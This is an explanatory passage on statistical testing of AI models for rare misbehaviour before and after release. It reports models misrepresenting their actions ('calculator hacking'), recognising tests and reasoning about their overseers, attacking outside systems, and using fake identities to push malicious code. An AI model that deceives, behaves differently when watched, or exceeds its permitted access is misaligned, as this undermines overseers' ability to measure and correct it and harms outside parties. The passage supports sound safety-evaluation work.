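The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the observed rate was 35.2. A developer with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have released the model and then found that the rate was more than three times the limit. A batch of 300 runs would probably have missed the behaviour too, since at the observed rate there is a 90% chance of seeing no cases. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the forecast error to differences between the simulated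 and real environments, which developers may be able to fix.

Simulation will usually miss the rarest failures. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, much as the EPA corrects for extra air samples taken on suspicious days. They also tested a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, which outsiders could use without access to OpenAI's records. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still small enough to separate common failures from rare ones.

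### Models that recognize a test

All these calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 could distinguish the two. When asked whether complete records came from tests, it classified at least 98.9% of the records from each conventional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

A model that can recognize a test when asked was not necessarily thinking about it at the time. The researchers therefore also searched the model's written thoughts for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how the overseers work. It appeared in 62 to 76% of runs in the two groups of alignment tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. In the alignment tests, other models also judged more often than in real conversations that such reasoning had affected the model's decisions.

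Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects it is being tested, and it suspects this in 76% of runs. Then only 72 of 300 clean runs are evidence about ordinary use, and the upper bound on the failure rate there rises from 1% to 4%. A larger batch doesn't solve the problem if the model recognizes every run as a test.

A model can also behave worse if it suspects that nothing it does is real. AISI could not establish when its July agents understood that they were acting on real people, and it named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its September results. If a model recognizes a test, the measured failure rate may therefore be too high or too low.

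More realistic tests are the best response so far. In the simulated deployments, all three of Williams and colleagues' measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real conversations. Tasks that involve many tools are harder to imitate. The researchers gave a simulator the original record, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network access. When another model was asked to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, it chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time. The improvement is encouraging, though a stronger model may notice differences that this one missed.

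### Retesting until the model passes

When a model fails a batch, its developer changes it and tests again. If the change did nothing, each new batch is another chance to pass by luck. A model that misbehaves once in 200 runs passes the 300-run batch 56% of the time. It passes at least one of two batches 80% of the time, and at least one of three 91% of the time. Trying several versions of a model and releasing the one that passes has the same effect.

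A developer can prevent this by making each retest stricter. Suppose it wants at most a 5% chance of ever passing a model that misbehaves once in 200 runs. It can allow half of that, 2.5%, for the first batch, half of the remainder for the second, and so on. The first batch then needs 736 runs without a failure, the second 875 and the third 1,013. Each retest needs only about 140 more runs than the one before, which adds little work when tasks are short.

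Stricter numbers do not help if the change merely taught the model to handle the scenarios it had failed. Retests therefore need scenarios that the people making the change have not seen. AISI similarly says that tests based on past incidents are valuable, but that a full assessment also has to find failures that no earlier model has shown. Astra's different results in OpenAI's and AISI's tests are a reason to take overfitting seriously, although the tests differed in too many ways to prove that it was the cause.

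Some developers will object that old failures should not count against a repaired model. This is fair if they can show what caused the failure and why the change removes it. The longer retest leaves the old failures out of the count but requires more evidence, because the previous attempt to produce a safe model did not work. Publishing the expected failure rate before release, as Williams and colleagues propose, adds a later check, since a model that passed by luck will fail more often in use than the published rate.

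### Results from an earlier version

If a developer has 3,000 clean runs of the old version and 300 of the new one, pooling them gives an upper bound of 0.09% on the failure rate, but the new version's runs alone support a bound of only 1%. Failure rates can change substantially between versions. In AISI's simulation, the rate of supply-chain attacks rose from 6.3% to 29.2% between two successive flagship models. Even in the smaller update from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 rates that Williams and colleagues tracked changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

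The old results still have some value, because the other nine rates changed less. As a compromise, the developer could count each old run as a tenth of a new one, which in the example would give the equivalent of 600 new runs and a bound of 0.5%. The size of the discount is a judgment, but the developer can check it against earlier updates. For severe kinds of misbehavior, it is safest not to count old runs at all and to require every version to pass a full batch of its own.

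Testing whether an update made a model worse takes more runs than many developers expect. They would need about 23,500 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting an increase from one failure in 1,000 runs to two. With a batch of 300, they could detect only a much larger change.

Behavior can also change without a known update. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed an AI interviewer that reviewers scored in batches. The largest jump in the scores came seven weeks after the last recorded update to the live system. It could have been a delayed effect of that update, an unrecorded change or a different group of interviewees, and the change log did not show which. In OpenAI's data, the rates often varied more within one deployment than between successive models, partly because the company adjusted the instructions given to the model.

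Developers who test a batch before release therefore need to keep counting failures afterwards, and a running score suits this well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic added a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of that model, yet the most worrying behavior emerged only in the monitored use that followed. It recommends releasing models in stages and renewing permission at each stage. At the observed rate, calculator hacking would appear about 35 times in a first stage of 100,000 conversations.

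### When one failure is enough

Counting failures gives a misleading remark about a calculator the same weight as an attack on a hospital. After its models had broken into outside organizations during tests, Anthropic searched its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the search. The review found the four incidents already known and no others as severe. That is one in 2.3 million flagged transcripts, and ruling out a rate that low would take about seven million runs without such an incident. All four incidents occurred in misconfigured evaluations built by the same partner, so the average also hides where the risk was concentrated.

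A threshold of one failure is statistically sound for an action that an acceptable model should practically never take. Suppose the developer would accept an attack on a real outside system at most once in a million runs. With that threshold, a batch of 300 runs has a 0.03% chance of a false alarm, compared with 26% if the acceptable rate were one in 1,000. A single attack is therefore strong evidence that the model is worse than acceptable, and the developer gains nothing by waiting for another.

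A second reason not to wait for another failure is that it may do irreversible harm. In July, AISI acted after one failure. Its security team noticed an unusual data transfer and traced it to a run in which an agent had proposed malicious code to a public software project under false identities. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

Before the test begins, the developer should write down which failures belong in this category, or staff will be tempted to downgrade an awkward result. Attempts to harm real people or systems clearly belong there, as does deliberately hiding an action from overseers. Simulated attacks are harder to classify, since they hurt nobody and the model may have known that. But Mythos 5 used fake identities against a real maintainer in July, and Astra used them in the simulation two months later, so the fact that an attack was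 simulated is a weak reason to ignore it.

A threshold of one would be too disruptive if every alarm meant abandoning the model. But the developer can at first just stop the runs, keep the records and find the cause, as nuclear plant owners do after any functional failure. If the test was faulty, the developer should check whether the fault explains everything, which it did not in AISI's case, before repairing the test and repeating the batch.
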